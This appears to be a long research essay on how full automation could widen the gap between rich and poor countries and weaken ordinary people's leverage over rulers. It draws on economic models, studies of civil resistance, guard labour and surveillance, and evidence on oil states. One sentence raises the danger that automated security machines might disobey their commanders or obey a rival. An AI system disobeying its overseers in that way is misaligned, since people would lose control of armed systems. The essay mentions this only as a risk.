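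Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that exporting cheap manufactured goods has been an enormously successful strategy over the past fifty years. Advisers once told South Korea to specialise in rice, but it chose industry because nobody had ever become rich by growing rice. Factory exports brought jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and experience, which let East Asian countries move on to more complicated products. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* adds that countries have nearly always started with clothing, which needs many workers and fairly simple machines. Countries that started later also developed faster, with South Korea outpacing Japan and China outpacing South Korea.

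Many countries never raised their living standards this way. Korinek and Stiglitz point to parts of Africa where the population is growing quickly and living standards are stagnant. Those countries have the most to lose if this way of growing richer is no longer available.

Full automation would stop poor countries from catching up by offering cheap labor, because a company that can make shirts more cheaply with machines has no reason to hire people in Bangladesh. Trammell and Patel expect countries' incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. If all income comes from capital, and every country saves the same share and earns the same return, every country's capital grows at the same rate and the gaps never close.

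Small differences in growth would widen the gap between regions. If capital compounds at 12 per cent a year in one region and 10 per cent in another, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.12/1.10 each year and doubles in about 38 years, so a fifteenfold gap would become thirtyfold. Over the same period, the slower region's capital would grow almost fortyfold, so its people could be much richer even though they had fallen much further behind. This would be dangerous only if they cared more about the gap than about their own well-being. Quah's finding that people's own well-being matters more than inequality for political upheaval suggests that many would not put the gap first.

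Some poor countries own minerals or oil that an automated economy would need. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, not its workers. But foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of those in South Africa. Even if the poorest half of humanity owned every natural resource on Earth, the roughly 5 per cent of world income that resources earn would give each of them only about 6 dollars a day. If output grew tenfold, each would get about 60 dollars a day, today's world average, but together they would still get only about 5 per cent of world income.

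Korinek and Stiglitz are more hopeful about resources if machines replace workers perfectly and natural resources stay scarce. In that case, all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to resource owners. Trammell and Patel also expect the share of income going to resource owners to rise eventually, when solar panels and robot factories fill the planet, but think it may stay low for a long time.

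Poor countries might also attract the factories themselves, since robots don't need a local workforce. But the factories would be difficult to tax, because investors could build the next one wherever taxes were lowest. A country might host a great deal of machinery and collect very little tax from it.

### How automation could widen the gap

Korinek and Stiglitz use a small model to explain how an invention can make the world richer and a whole country poorer. The poor country owns no capital and exports goods made by its workers. Rich countries combine those goods with capital. World output is

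Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

where K is capital, L is labour, and workers receive the fraction 1 − α of output. A labour-saving invention raises α. Suppose there are 2 units of capital per worker and α rises from one third to one half. Output per worker goes up by 12 per cent, but pay falls by 16 per cent, and the poor country has no other income. With 10 units of capital per worker, the same invention would raise pay by 10 per cent, because the world would gain so much from needing less scarce labour.

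Pay may recover later, since higher profits encourage owners to build more machines for people to work with. But if land or minerals are also scarce, their owners may take the gains. A government can tax the winners in its own country to compensate the losers, but there is no world government to do this between countries.

In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) study the gap with a larger model. It has a rich region and a poor one, and workers can't move between them. The regions differ only in general productivity, which stands for institutions and everything else that lets one country produce more than another from the same inputs. The model's "robots" include all AI and automation. They replace workers but make ordinary capital, such as buildings, more useful.

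Higher productivity means higher wages, and firms have more reason to buy robots where wages are high:

robots per worker in the rich region ÷ robots per worker in the poor region = (rich wage ÷ poor wage)^σ

Here σ measures how easily robots replace workers. At the start, output per person in the model is 15 times higher in the rich region, about the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. Income from robots makes up 4 per cent of the rich region's income. If σ is 3, wages are about 14.1 times higher in the rich region, so each worker there has about 2,800 times as many robots as a worker in the poor region. Robots then become twice as productive in both regions, which helps the poor region little because it has hardly any. The table shows the long-run results.

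| σ | Rise in output per person, rich region | Rise in output per person, poor region | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 15 to 1 |
| 2 | 14.5% | 0.9% | 17 to 1 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.15% | 21 to 1 |

The 39 per cent is the paper's own figure, and the rest follow from its equations and starting values.

The years in between could be worse for the poor region. When σ is 3, its output falls temporarily because savers send their money to the rich region, where robots yield a higher return. Wages fall in both regions but take longer to recover in the poor one. The poor region's savers eventually own part of the rich region's machines, and the income lets them consume more than their region produces. A ban on sending money abroad would prevent most of the damage, but the region would also lose this income. A country that relied on income from foreign shares would depend on foreign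 courts to uphold its ownership, much as citizens on a basic income depend on the owners.

In another version of the model, robots replace only unskilled workers, and the poor region specialises in goods that need a lot of unskilled labour. The price of those goods falls as robots improve, and the poor region's output can fall permanently.

These results depend heavily on σ. Alonso and colleagues suggest a value between 1.5 and 3, partly because countries with higher wages have disproportionately more industrial robots. In 43 countries in 2010, a 1 per cent higher wage went with about 1.65 per cent more robots per worker. When they looked at changes over time, the figure was about 3 if they left out Iran, Argentina and Greece, but barely above 1 if they included them. At a value of 1, the model predicts no divergence. They describe these figures as rough and do not claim to have estimated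 σ rigorously.

The model also works better for the approach to full automation than for full automation itself. If σ is 3 and robot productivity doubles three times, the rich region's economy grows without limit instead of levelling off. In that case, Trammell and Patel's simpler claim about starting capital is the better guide.

### Whether cheap AI could help poor countries most

The spread of industrial robots gives some reason to doubt that automation will stay in rich countries. Alonso and colleagues report that middle-income countries had about 5 per cent of the world's industrial robots in 2010 and almost 24 per cent in 2016. China accounted for much of the increase, and Korinek and Stiglitz think it may be among the countries that gain from AI. This reason for doubt does not extend to the poorest countries. The robot figures are also ten years old and cover factory machines, so they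 are weak evidence about who gains from today's AI.

Poor countries could gain most from AI as a source of expertise. Rafizadeh expects the gap to widen at first, because rich countries have the chips, the engineers and reliable electricity. He thinks cheap AI could later advise a farmer about crop disease, teach a student in a village with poor schools, or help a health worker make a diagnosis. A city with plenty of doctors would gain less from an AI diagnosis than a village with none. Rafizadeh offers this as an opinion and gives no measurements.

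In the IMF model, with σ at 3, doubling the productivity of robots raises the poor region's output by only 0.15 per cent, while raising the region's general productivity by 10 per cent increases its output by about 16 per cent. So AI advice that made clinics, farms and government offices work slightly better could do far more for a poor country than better robots. The gap would narrow, however, only if poor countries gained more from this advice than rich ones did.

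*How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* (Alonso, Kothari and Rehman, 2020) likewise urges developing countries to raise productivity and improve workers' skills. That is good advice while machines still need skilled people to work with them, but skills would be worth little in export markets once machines could do skilled work more cheaply too.

The Argument suggests that AI could help poor countries build industries that sell mainly to their own people, by reducing their need for imported expertise. The essay is still pessimistic. A commenter replies that communities could pool their money to buy a few robots and use the earnings to buy more. This could eventually make them rich, but they might not catch up with rich countries, which would be reinvesting too. Korinek and Stiglitz see another obstacle. Private companies hold much of the knowledge behind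 AI, whereas more of the earlier technology that poor countries copied came from publicly funded research.

### From a wider gap to disorder

A large gap does not cause a breakdown by itself. Output per person in the United States is already about 15 times that of low-income countries, and this has not caused American society to collapse. People who expect a wider gap to cause disorder therefore describe a series of steps between the two, and the evidence for the later steps is weaker.

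The first step is the loss of export income. Economic models show how this could happen, and under full automation it is almost true by definition, at least for goods that can be shipped, such as socks, which nobody buys to feel connected to the person who made them. The timing is much less certain. Another commenter under The Argument's essay asks what evidence there is that a robot will soon sew more cheaply than a worker in a poor country. But exporters might suffer before then. TRAILS's *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made* warns that countries that have invested heavily in AI-run factories may keep them producing regardless of demand and dump the surplus abroad.

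Governments in some countries, though not all, might then be unable to cover their spending. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a crowded country that has little farmland, exports manufactured goods and imports food. If wages in its export industries fell below the cost of food, much of the population would go hungry. A country with enough land could fall back on producing for itself, and AI might improve its harvests. Oil exporters would face a similar danger if AI sharply reduced the world's demand for oil. Tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help, and many poor countries already struggle to collect taxes because so many people work informally.

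Countries with valuable minerals might become more violent. The Argument predicts that mining will need little local labour, so whoever ran the internationally recognised government could sell mining rights and keep the money. A coup would then bring enormous wealth and leave the losers with nothing, which would plausibly make coups more tempting. The essay also warns of endless violence and mass killing, but this is conjecture, since rulers might also use the money to buy off rivals or equip a loyal army.

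People would have stronger reasons to leave poor countries, and rich countries would have weaker reasons to admit them. The Argument notes that the strongest case for immigration today is the work immigrants do. Without that work, voters would see newcomers mainly as more people to share the payments with. Alonso and colleagues mention that migration of unskilled workers could reduce the divergence in their model, so closing the borders would remove one of the few things that might narrow the gap. This step is plausible, though political attitudes to immigration also depend on crime, culture and family ties. It leaves open whether the migrants shut out could destabilise a rich country.

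Under full automation, rich countries would also almost certainly have less reason to trade with poor ones. They would still want minerals, but they would no longer need cheap labour, and poor customers would have little to spend. The effect on aid is less certain. The Argument finds little precedent for large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones, and Trammell and Patel call the hope of international redistribution utopian.

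But as the gap grew, rich regions could help poor ones more by giving away the same share of their income. Suppose two regions have equal populations and one is 15 times richer. If the rich region gives away 0.7 per cent of its income, the United Nations' long-standing target for aid, the poor region's income rises by 10.5 per cent. If the rich region is 150 times richer, the same share more than doubles the poor region's income. A few generous countries or billionaires could therefore prevent much of the hunger that this view predicts, though poor governments would have no way to make them continue.

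The last step is the loss of common rules, such as respect for borders and trade agreements. *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026) argues that democracy and international cooperation both depend on people needing one another economically. If AI made one country far more productive than the rest, that country would gain less from trade and have less reason to maintain rules that protect its trading partners. The post distinguishes "maritime" powers, which depend on trade, from "continental" ones, which try to supply themselves, and AI could make the continental strategy more attractive. This step is conjecture, and the post calls its own reasoning "fairly speculative".

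*AGI and war* explains why a powerful country might go further and take what it wants. Most of the value in today's economy comes from people, so a war that kills them destroys much of what the winner might have gained. That would no longer be true if machines did the work and land and minerals mattered more than the population. Reed reports a similar worry from the Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht, that a country that had to buy its AI from a dominant power would have little economic leverage if that power demanded territory or a military base. Leicht proposes that allied democracies build their own advanced models for roughly 500 billion dollars over four years, but the poorest countries could not afford to join.

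Moderately rich countries might have more to bargain with. Forethought considers a future in which the United States produces 99 per cent of world output, and argues that countries such as Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom should use America's need for their help in competing with China as leverage. They could lose that leverage once the competition ended. While the competition lasted, rival powers would also have reason to court poor countries for minerals and bases. A single victor could ignore most of these countries, and I think it would be more likely to neglect than to conquer those with little that the victor's machines could use.

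## Does holding power still require people?

Rulers can close the border to foreigners, but they have to live with their own population. If keeping order takes hundreds of thousands of police and soldiers, it lasts only as long as most of them obey, and Hanauer's warning about pitchforks deserves to be taken seriously. If a few hundred loyal people with machines could keep order, Smith is probably right that the owners could stay in charge however unpopular they became.

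### What makes uprisings succeed

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them tried to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a region. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its aim within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

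Their explanation is largely about the people who work for the regime. A soldier who defects to armed rebels may be killed by them, or by his own side for deserting. Defecting to an unarmed crowd is safer, and shooting at one is harder to justify afterwards. A massacre of peaceful marchers can also turn the regime's supporters against it, which researchers call *backfire*.

Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections only when large parts of the security forces stopped carrying out orders. This happened in 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. They estimate that defections multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success, rather than its probability of success, by 46. If a campaign would otherwise succeed once for every four times it failed, its chance of success would rise from 20 to about 92 per cent, leaving partial successes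 aside. E-International Relations' review of their later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, gives the increase in the probability of success as 60 per cent.

The figure of 46 comes from only 94 nonviolent campaigns, so reclassifying a few might change it a great deal. Stephan and Chenoweth also say that their data cannot establish cause. Soldiers may, for example, desert a government because they can see it is about to fall. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defections in the security forces, though officials or business leaders may have changed sides instead. The data also leave out movements that the police crushed before anyone noticed them, which would be the most common kind of failure in a heavily surveilled society.

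*How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) reanalyses the book's evidence and concludes that it gives no clear basis for saying that peaceful campaigns do substantially better than violent ones. It reports that the book misstates some results and that modest, reasonable changes to the statistical analysis alter others. This criticism matters less here than to an activist choosing tactics, because soldiers could decide the outcome of either kind of revolt. It is still a reason to be cautious about the exact size of any effect in these data.

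East Timor is a useful case because its rulers had little need of its people. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and by 1980 its army had destroyed most of the armed resistance and killed nearly a third of the population. The movement then turned mainly to protest. In 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people in a funeral procession, and a British filmmaker filmed the killings. Timorese activists responded by taking their struggle to Indonesia, where they studied at the universities, worked with opposition leaders and marched in the streets. They had realised that they shared an enemy with Indonesians who wanted President Suharto gone. Suharto fell in 1998, and the following year almost 80 per cent of Timorese voters chose independence.

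The Timorese could do little harm to their rulers by themselves. Much of their influence came through Indonesians and foreign governments whose cooperation the rulers needed. People without work in an automated society could try the same thing by winning over technicians, officers or the owners' children. But they would have nobody to win over if the rulers needed no one outside their own circle.

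### Why fewer uprisings succeed now

Uprisings have become more common and less successful. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counts 96 nonviolent campaigns that began between 2010 and 2019, more than in any earlier decade since 1900. As many as 65 per cent of them succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 per cent have since 2010. The success rate of violent campaigns has fallen to 8 per cent. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* at Harvard reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010, but it doesn't explain how it counted them.

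One possible cause is that governments have learned from their predecessors' mistakes. According to Waging Nonviolence (2017), Chenoweth groups their newer methods into keeping elites loyal, infiltrating and dividing the opposition, and strengthening their claim to legitimacy. An infiltrator who persuades a few protesters to throw petrol bombs gives the police an excuse to attack everyone. Governments have also kept using force. Peace Science Digest reports that 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, up from 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006, although mass killings became rarer.

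Chenoweth puts more of the blame on the movements. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. More than half of the recent movements had a violent fringe, up from about a third. Organisers can now use social media to fill a square within hours, but the people who come may never have met and often have no plan for the following week. Chenoweth also thinks the movements rely too heavily on marches and too little on strikes.

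Changes in protest movements cannot easily explain why armed rebellions have also become less successful, since guerrillas don't depend on social media. The end of the Cold War may explain part of this decline, because the superpowers stopped arming so many rebels. But governments' growing ability to watch and divide their opponents could have hurt both protest movements and rebellions, so I give it more weight than Chenoweth does.

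The decline began long before machines could police anyone. If Chenoweth is right that strikes do more than marches, full automation would make the decline worse. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong struck to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, and the government closed all but three crossings. A march by people whose work nobody needed would have put much less pressure on the government.

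### When the forces had to choose

In September 2025, young people in Madagascar began protesting about water and power cuts. On 11 October, soldiers from the army unit CAPSAT told other troops to refuse orders to shoot and joined the crowds in the capital. President Andry Rajoelina fled the country, and within days a CAPSAT colonel had taken power. The same unit had helped put Rajoelina in office in 2009.

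Nepal's government fell even faster. On 8 September 2025, police fired on young people protesting against corruption and a ban on social media, killing 19. The next day, crowds set fire to the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army took control of the streets that night but didn't try to put Oli back in office. Its chief helped negotiate an interim government. Thaler (2026) notes in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* that Nepalis chose the interim prime minister through a poll on Discord, an online chat service. The poll could influence the outcome because the army was willing to accept a civilian government.

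Nicaragua's security forces stayed loyal to President Daniel Ortega. Protests in 2018 raised hopes that he would fall, but police and armed supporters of the government killed several hundred people. Ortega and his wife, Rosario Murillo, have since built what Thaler calls the most repressive dictatorship in the Americas. In Bahrain in 2011, a Sunni monarchy crushed a movement supported mainly by the Shia majority. The monarchy had recruited many of its police from Sunni communities abroad, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to help. Foreign police are unlikely to have relatives among the protesters, so a ruler who fears defection can reduce the risk without machines by hiring outsiders, if he can afford them and trusts them more than his own people.

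### How many guards an unequal society uses

Bowles and Jayadev (2004), in *Guard Labor*, tried to measure how much of an economy's effort goes into keeping order. *Guard labour* is the work of police, soldiers, private security guards and others who protect property or impose discipline, including in the workplace. Econlib (2007) quotes their estimate that roughly one in four American workers did this kind of work, four times the share in 1890 and more than twice the share in Sweden. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, find that guard labour rose from 19.5 per cent of the US labour force in 1950 to 29.4 per cent in 2017.

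These figures make keeping order look extremely labour-intensive, but they include many people whose job is to make other people work. Petach and Wilson define guard labour by that purpose. A factory without workers needs no foremen, so full automation would eliminate much of this guard labour at once. The number of people who protect property and the state is a better guide to what would remain. A Quartz article about Bowles and Jayadev's work puts this number at 5.2 million Americans in 2011, or about one in sixty, including soldiers and people who made weapons.

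At the same rate, the imagined country of fifty million would need about 830,000 guards, but only 50,000 households own its machines. Even if each household supplied one trustworthy son or daughter, the owners would still rely on outsiders for most of their protection. Machines would have to replace about 94 per cent of the guards before these family members could fill the remaining posts. A smaller reduction would let the owners pay the remaining guards more and choose them more carefully, but those guards could still refuse an order.

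More unequal countries also seem to employ more guards. Bowles and Jayadev compared 16 countries in 2000, and according to The Society Pages, the United States had both the most income inequality and the largest share of workers in protective services. Inequality may create a need for guards, but differences in crime or gun ownership might explain the pattern instead. Most people also worked in these countries, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how many guards a society with a Gini coefficient of 0.95 would need.

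### What mass armies did for ordinary people

Smith argues that guns gave ordinary people power because rulers needed large numbers of them to fight. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) tested a rival explanation, that armies grew because of railways, using figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table gives the averages for years when those powers were at war.

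| Century | Average army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Before railways, an army had to carry its food by wagon or take it from nearby farms, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways removed this limit. Onorato and colleagues find that armies at war were about two million men larger on average after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a campaign, and that the share of the population under arms rose by about two percentage points. They find no similar jump after the French Revolution of 1789, which many historians consider the origin of the mass army.

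After about 1970, the share of people in the military fell to roughly its level before 1859. Onorato and colleagues suggest that guided missiles and other precise weapons made it less useful, and more dangerous, to gather huge numbers of men in one place. This part of their evidence is weaker, because the great powers fought few wars after 1970 and much else changed at the same time.

These figures are evidence against Smith's account of how ordinary people gained power. Armies had adopted guns long before 1800, yet rulers had no larger a share of their people in the army in the nineteenth century than in the seventeenth. Some early rulers also relied heavily on foreign soldiers. About half of the Dutch army was foreign in the seventeenth century, as were more than four fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several key battles late in the Thirty Years War. But the figures support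 Smith's broader point that a new weapon can make soldiers less necessary, since that seems to have happened already.

Mass military service gave ordinary people something to bargain with. Onorato and colleagues note that governments have often granted new rights to the people they asked to fight, an idea that goes back to a Greek text of the fifth century BC. A handful of countries introduced universal suffrage around the First World War. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and lowered the age to 19 for men who had served in the war. The mass wars of the twentieth century also coincided with more progressive taxes and a steep fall in the share of income going to the rich.

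But military service didn't always bring a say in government. The Soviet Union and communist China conscripted millions of men without letting them choose their rulers. Onorato and colleagues point out that people who fight may gain the same rights as everyone else even when those rights are very limited. Britain's nineteenth-century voting reforms came without conscription, so military service cannot explain them.

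The end of the mass army is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when rulers stop needing people for a major purpose. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer called up. Many other countries became democracies in the decades that followed. This suggests that people can keep their rights for at least half a century after losing some of the leverage that helped to win them. However, governments still needed their work and taxes throughout that time, and full automation would remove that leverage too.

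### What machines already do

Automation has advanced furthest in surveillance. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of local unrest in China with government contracts for facial recognition. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. To test whether it worked, they looked at weather that usually encourages protest. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology.

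This is some of the best evidence that AI can already help a government prevent revolt. If cameras deter people from protesting, the government also doesn't have to test whether its soldiers would shoot protesters. But the evidence comes from China, which has large numbers of human police who still have to visit the people the cameras identify. It also shows only that surveillance reduced unrest. People in many Chinese cities still protested against pandemic restrictions in November 2022. The government abandoned most of those restrictions within weeks, although the spread of the virus and economic damage may have mattered more than the protests.

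Machines can also do some crowd control. The Associated Press reported in November 2022 that Israel had installed turrets in the West Bank that could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at Palestinian protesters. The turrets used AI to track targets, while soldiers operated them by remote control. Such turrets need fewer people than a line of riot police and keep their operators away from the crowd. Protesters have less chance of winning over soldiers they never meet, although those soldiers can still refuse to fire.

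The number of people needed to fight a war depends on the weapons used. According to War on the Rocks, long-range precision weapons require highly trained people and elaborate organisation, and the United States had a near-monopoly on them for nearly two decades after the mid-1990s. These weapons made huge armies less useful but left governments dependent on specialists. Small drones are much cheaper and have spread much further. By 2025 both sides in the war in Ukraine were using them in enormous numbers, and some drones could steer themselves towards a target after losing contact with their operator. Both armies still needed pilots, technicians and drivers to keep the drones in use, and infantry to hold ground.

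Rules on autonomous weapons have changed less than the technology. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and the department can revise it.

Machines can generally kill a person more easily than they can arrest one. To arrest a suspect, police may have to climb stairs, search a flat, identify him and take him away alive. Drones can do very little of this. In the early years, rulers who had lost their police might therefore be able to watch people and kill them but have few options in between. A government that responded to every illegal meeting with a missile strike would risk the kind of backfire that Stephan and Chenoweth describe, as long as it still depended on anyone who might be outraged.

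### Who would still be needed

Under strictly full automation, the rulers would need people only to decide what the machines should do. The more practical questions are which jobs would last longest before then, and how quickly the people doing them could hurt a government by stopping work.

Soldiers and police can bring down a government quickly by refusing orders. If a unit won't clear a square of protesters, the government may fall that night. Technicians who repair armed robots would have much less power. Suppose a government has 100,000 of these robots, and 1 per cent of those still working break down each week. If every technician went on strike, the government would still have about 59,000 working robots after a year. If 5 per cent broke down each week, it would have about 7,000. A strike could therefore matter a great deal in a long conflict but hardly at all in a short one. The government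 would also have months to find or train replacements.

Power workers could put pressure on rulers quickly, because data centres stop without electricity. Rulers could prepare by giving the security forces their own generators, and drones with onboard computers would keep flying until their batteries ran down. A chip cutoff would take longer to have an effect, because a government could stockpile enough for several years, but making advanced chips takes thousands of specialists and equipment from several countries. The rulers of a small country might stop depending on their own people and still depend on a foreign supplier, who could ask for something in return.

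It is harder to say whether AI could replace informants. Before 1989, the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informants, together about one East German in sixty. AI could do much of the informants' work by reading messages and listening to calls. But people who know this can leave their phones at home and meet in someone's kitchen, and the state then needs an informant there. Even that informant might be unnecessary if homes were full of machines with microphones that people couldn't do without. The Stasi's history also shows that information achieves little by itself. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition in 1989, but when tens of thousands marched through Leipzig that October, the security forces did not open fire, and the regime collapsed within weeks.

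Someone would still have to decide whom the machines should arrest or attack, though a few commanders and their closest staff might be enough. A ruler could secure the obedience that Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their model much more easily from fifty people than from 830,000, because the ruler could know all fifty personally and make them rich. A separate danger is that the machines might not obey the commanders, or might obey a rival who stole the password.

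Nobody can reliably predict how long each of these jobs will last. Machines will probably monitor cameras long before they can search a house, and a country that can build its own robots may still import its chips for decades. If so, for a time rulers will need few ordinary police but still rely on technicians and suppliers. Those people would be well paid and have a lot to lose from a revolt, so the majority could not count on their help.

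### Whether AI would help the ruled

AI could help a protest movement with some of what Chenoweth thinks recent movements lack. A small group with no money could use it to plan a campaign, translate leaflets, answer legal questions or keep a thousand volunteers supplied. Activists have already tried simple versions of this. The Ash Center describes a chatbot that gave Venezuelans accurate information about how to vote. Thaler finds that people in several countries organised successfully with digital tools despite state surveillance.

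The government would have the same tools, and probably better ones. It could read the movement's messages and create fake members who joined its online groups, gained people's trust and then called for violence. An infiltrator used to cost a police officer's salary, but a convincing fake activist might soon cost almost nothing. If the movement relied on a company's AI, the government could also order the company to cut off access when the movement needed it most.

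Meeting in person would protect a movement from fake members, and Thaler argues that local, face-to-face organising is important and neglected. But organising this way gives up much of the speed that makes AI useful.

AI would help the ruled most while their rulers still depended on human police. Chenoweth told the interviewer Terry Messman that most dictators find it extremely difficult to keep their security forces obedient indefinitely when huge numbers of people keep taking part in a peaceful campaign. AI might help a movement grow that large and reach the families of the security forces. If machines replaced those forces, a crowd of a million could still block roads and damage power lines, but it could not persuade the machines to disobey.

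## Do governments that can live without their people's work provide for them?

A ruler with enough oil can pay soldiers, build palaces and import food without taxing anyone's wages. A state that lives mainly on income from a resource in this way is called a *rentier state*. Rentier states are the closest existing parallel to an automated society, whose rulers would live on income from machines. Some give their citizens free hospitals and easy government jobs, while in others most people are desperately poor and the ruler's family buys mansions abroad.

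### Why rulers invest in people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that automation would push rulers to neglect their people. They think governments and companies look after people because people bring in money, as taxpayers and workers, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. Governments build schools and roads and keep courts honest because this helps people earn more and pay more tax. Technology companies offer programmers shares and free laundry because a rival would otherwise hire them.

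Suppose a school place costs 1,000 dollars and raises a child's lifetime earnings by 5,000. A government that takes 30 per cent of earnings in tax gets back 1,500 dollars, which more than covers the place. An oil state that takes 5 per cent gets back only 250. Under full automation the government would get back nothing, because the child would never earn a wage. Drago and Laine argue that parents without incomes couldn't pay for the human teachers many would still want, and that the government would have no financial reason to pay for them.

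They expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the effect of oil. Oil states still need people to run them and have some reason to train their citizens for the day the oil runs out. AI would not run out, and it could replace officials and soldiers too. A warning sign would be governments getting a much larger share of their revenue from corporate taxes. These taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

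Competition between countries could make matters worse, because a government that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income might fall behind one that didn't. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the other gives a tenth of its output to its citizens and grows by 18 per cent. After thirty years the first economy is about two thirds larger. That would matter greatly in an arms race, but a country with allies could probably tolerate the gap.

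Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such pressures for a long time, but they think incentives eventually outweigh them. *The Intelligence Curse* gives ancient warfare as an example. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became less concentrated. But as with Noah Smith's guns, cheap weapons alone weren't enough to spread power. The kings of Assyria equipped huge armies with iron and shared very little power with them.

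The argument is convincing about the money that people bring in, but less so about the threat they pose, which need not shrink as the ruler gets richer. Suppose a ruler receives 100 billion dollars a year and a health service would cost 1 billion. Even a ruler who cared only about this year's money would pay for the service if it cut the chance of being overthrown by more than one percentage point. If the ruler's income rose to a trillion, that threshold would fall to a tenth of a point. A richer ruler therefore has more reason to buy safety, provided that people are still dangerous and that hospitals pacify them more cheaply than police do.

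### What oil does for dictators

Scholars of the Middle East noticed long ago that its oil states were rich but undemocratic. They could not easily tell whether oil was responsible, because nearly every government in the region was authoritarian. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) therefore compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East and after he accounted for other differences.

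Oil might have this effect in several ways. Governments that can sell oil may tax people less, so people have less reason to demand a say in how the money is spent. In Kuwait and Qatar, for example, the rulers became less accountable to the old merchant families after oil was discovered. Governments can also use oil money to buy support with jobs and favours, or to pay for police and soldiers. Growth from oil may also not bring the social changes, such as better education and more specialised jobs, that often come before democracy. Ross found at least limited support for each explanation. He also quotes John Waterbury, who doubts the tax explanation and argues that heavy taxes in the Middle East have provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

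The spending explanation matters most here because it means that rulers provide for people whose work they don't need. Morrison, in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, finds that dictatorships with more non-tax income spend more on social programmes, and that both dictatorships and democracies with more of this income are more stable. This is evidence against Drago and Laine's prediction that such rulers would neglect their people. However, some of this income is foreign aid, which donors often require governments to spend on clinics and schools. A ruler whose income came from robots would have no donor to impose that requirement.

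Force doesn't seem to be the main reason oil regimes last. The political scientist Benjamin Smith found in *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World, 1960–1999* (2004) that oil wealth generally made regimes more durable and that repression did not account for the effect. He suggests looking at how rulers of oil states built strong coalitions of supporters. Those rulers needed their supporters, so the finding does not show that a ruler with an automated army would build such a coalition.

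By 2015, the link between oil and lasting dictatorship looked fairly secure. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites an analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Oil also helped individual dictators stay in office longer.

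### The dispute over oil and democracy

A comparison between countries can mislead if something else makes a country both undemocratic and dependent on oil. A corrupt government, for instance, might ruin every other industry and leave oil as the only export. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by following each country over time, in some cases from 1800. If oil harms democracy, Venezuela, for example, should have become less democratic as it relied more on oil.

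They found no such pattern overall. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. Statistical tests on a much larger group of countries also showed no sign that oil harmed democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. No country produced even 100 dollars' worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so there was very little oil to study for most of the two centuries. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments seized their assets or forced them to accept terms more favourable to the state. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

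Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often as those that produced at least 500 dollars' worth per person. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic, so Haber and Menaldo found no harm to democracy from oil when they compared each country with its own past. Andersen and Ross point out that countries without oil became more democratic much faster over the same years.

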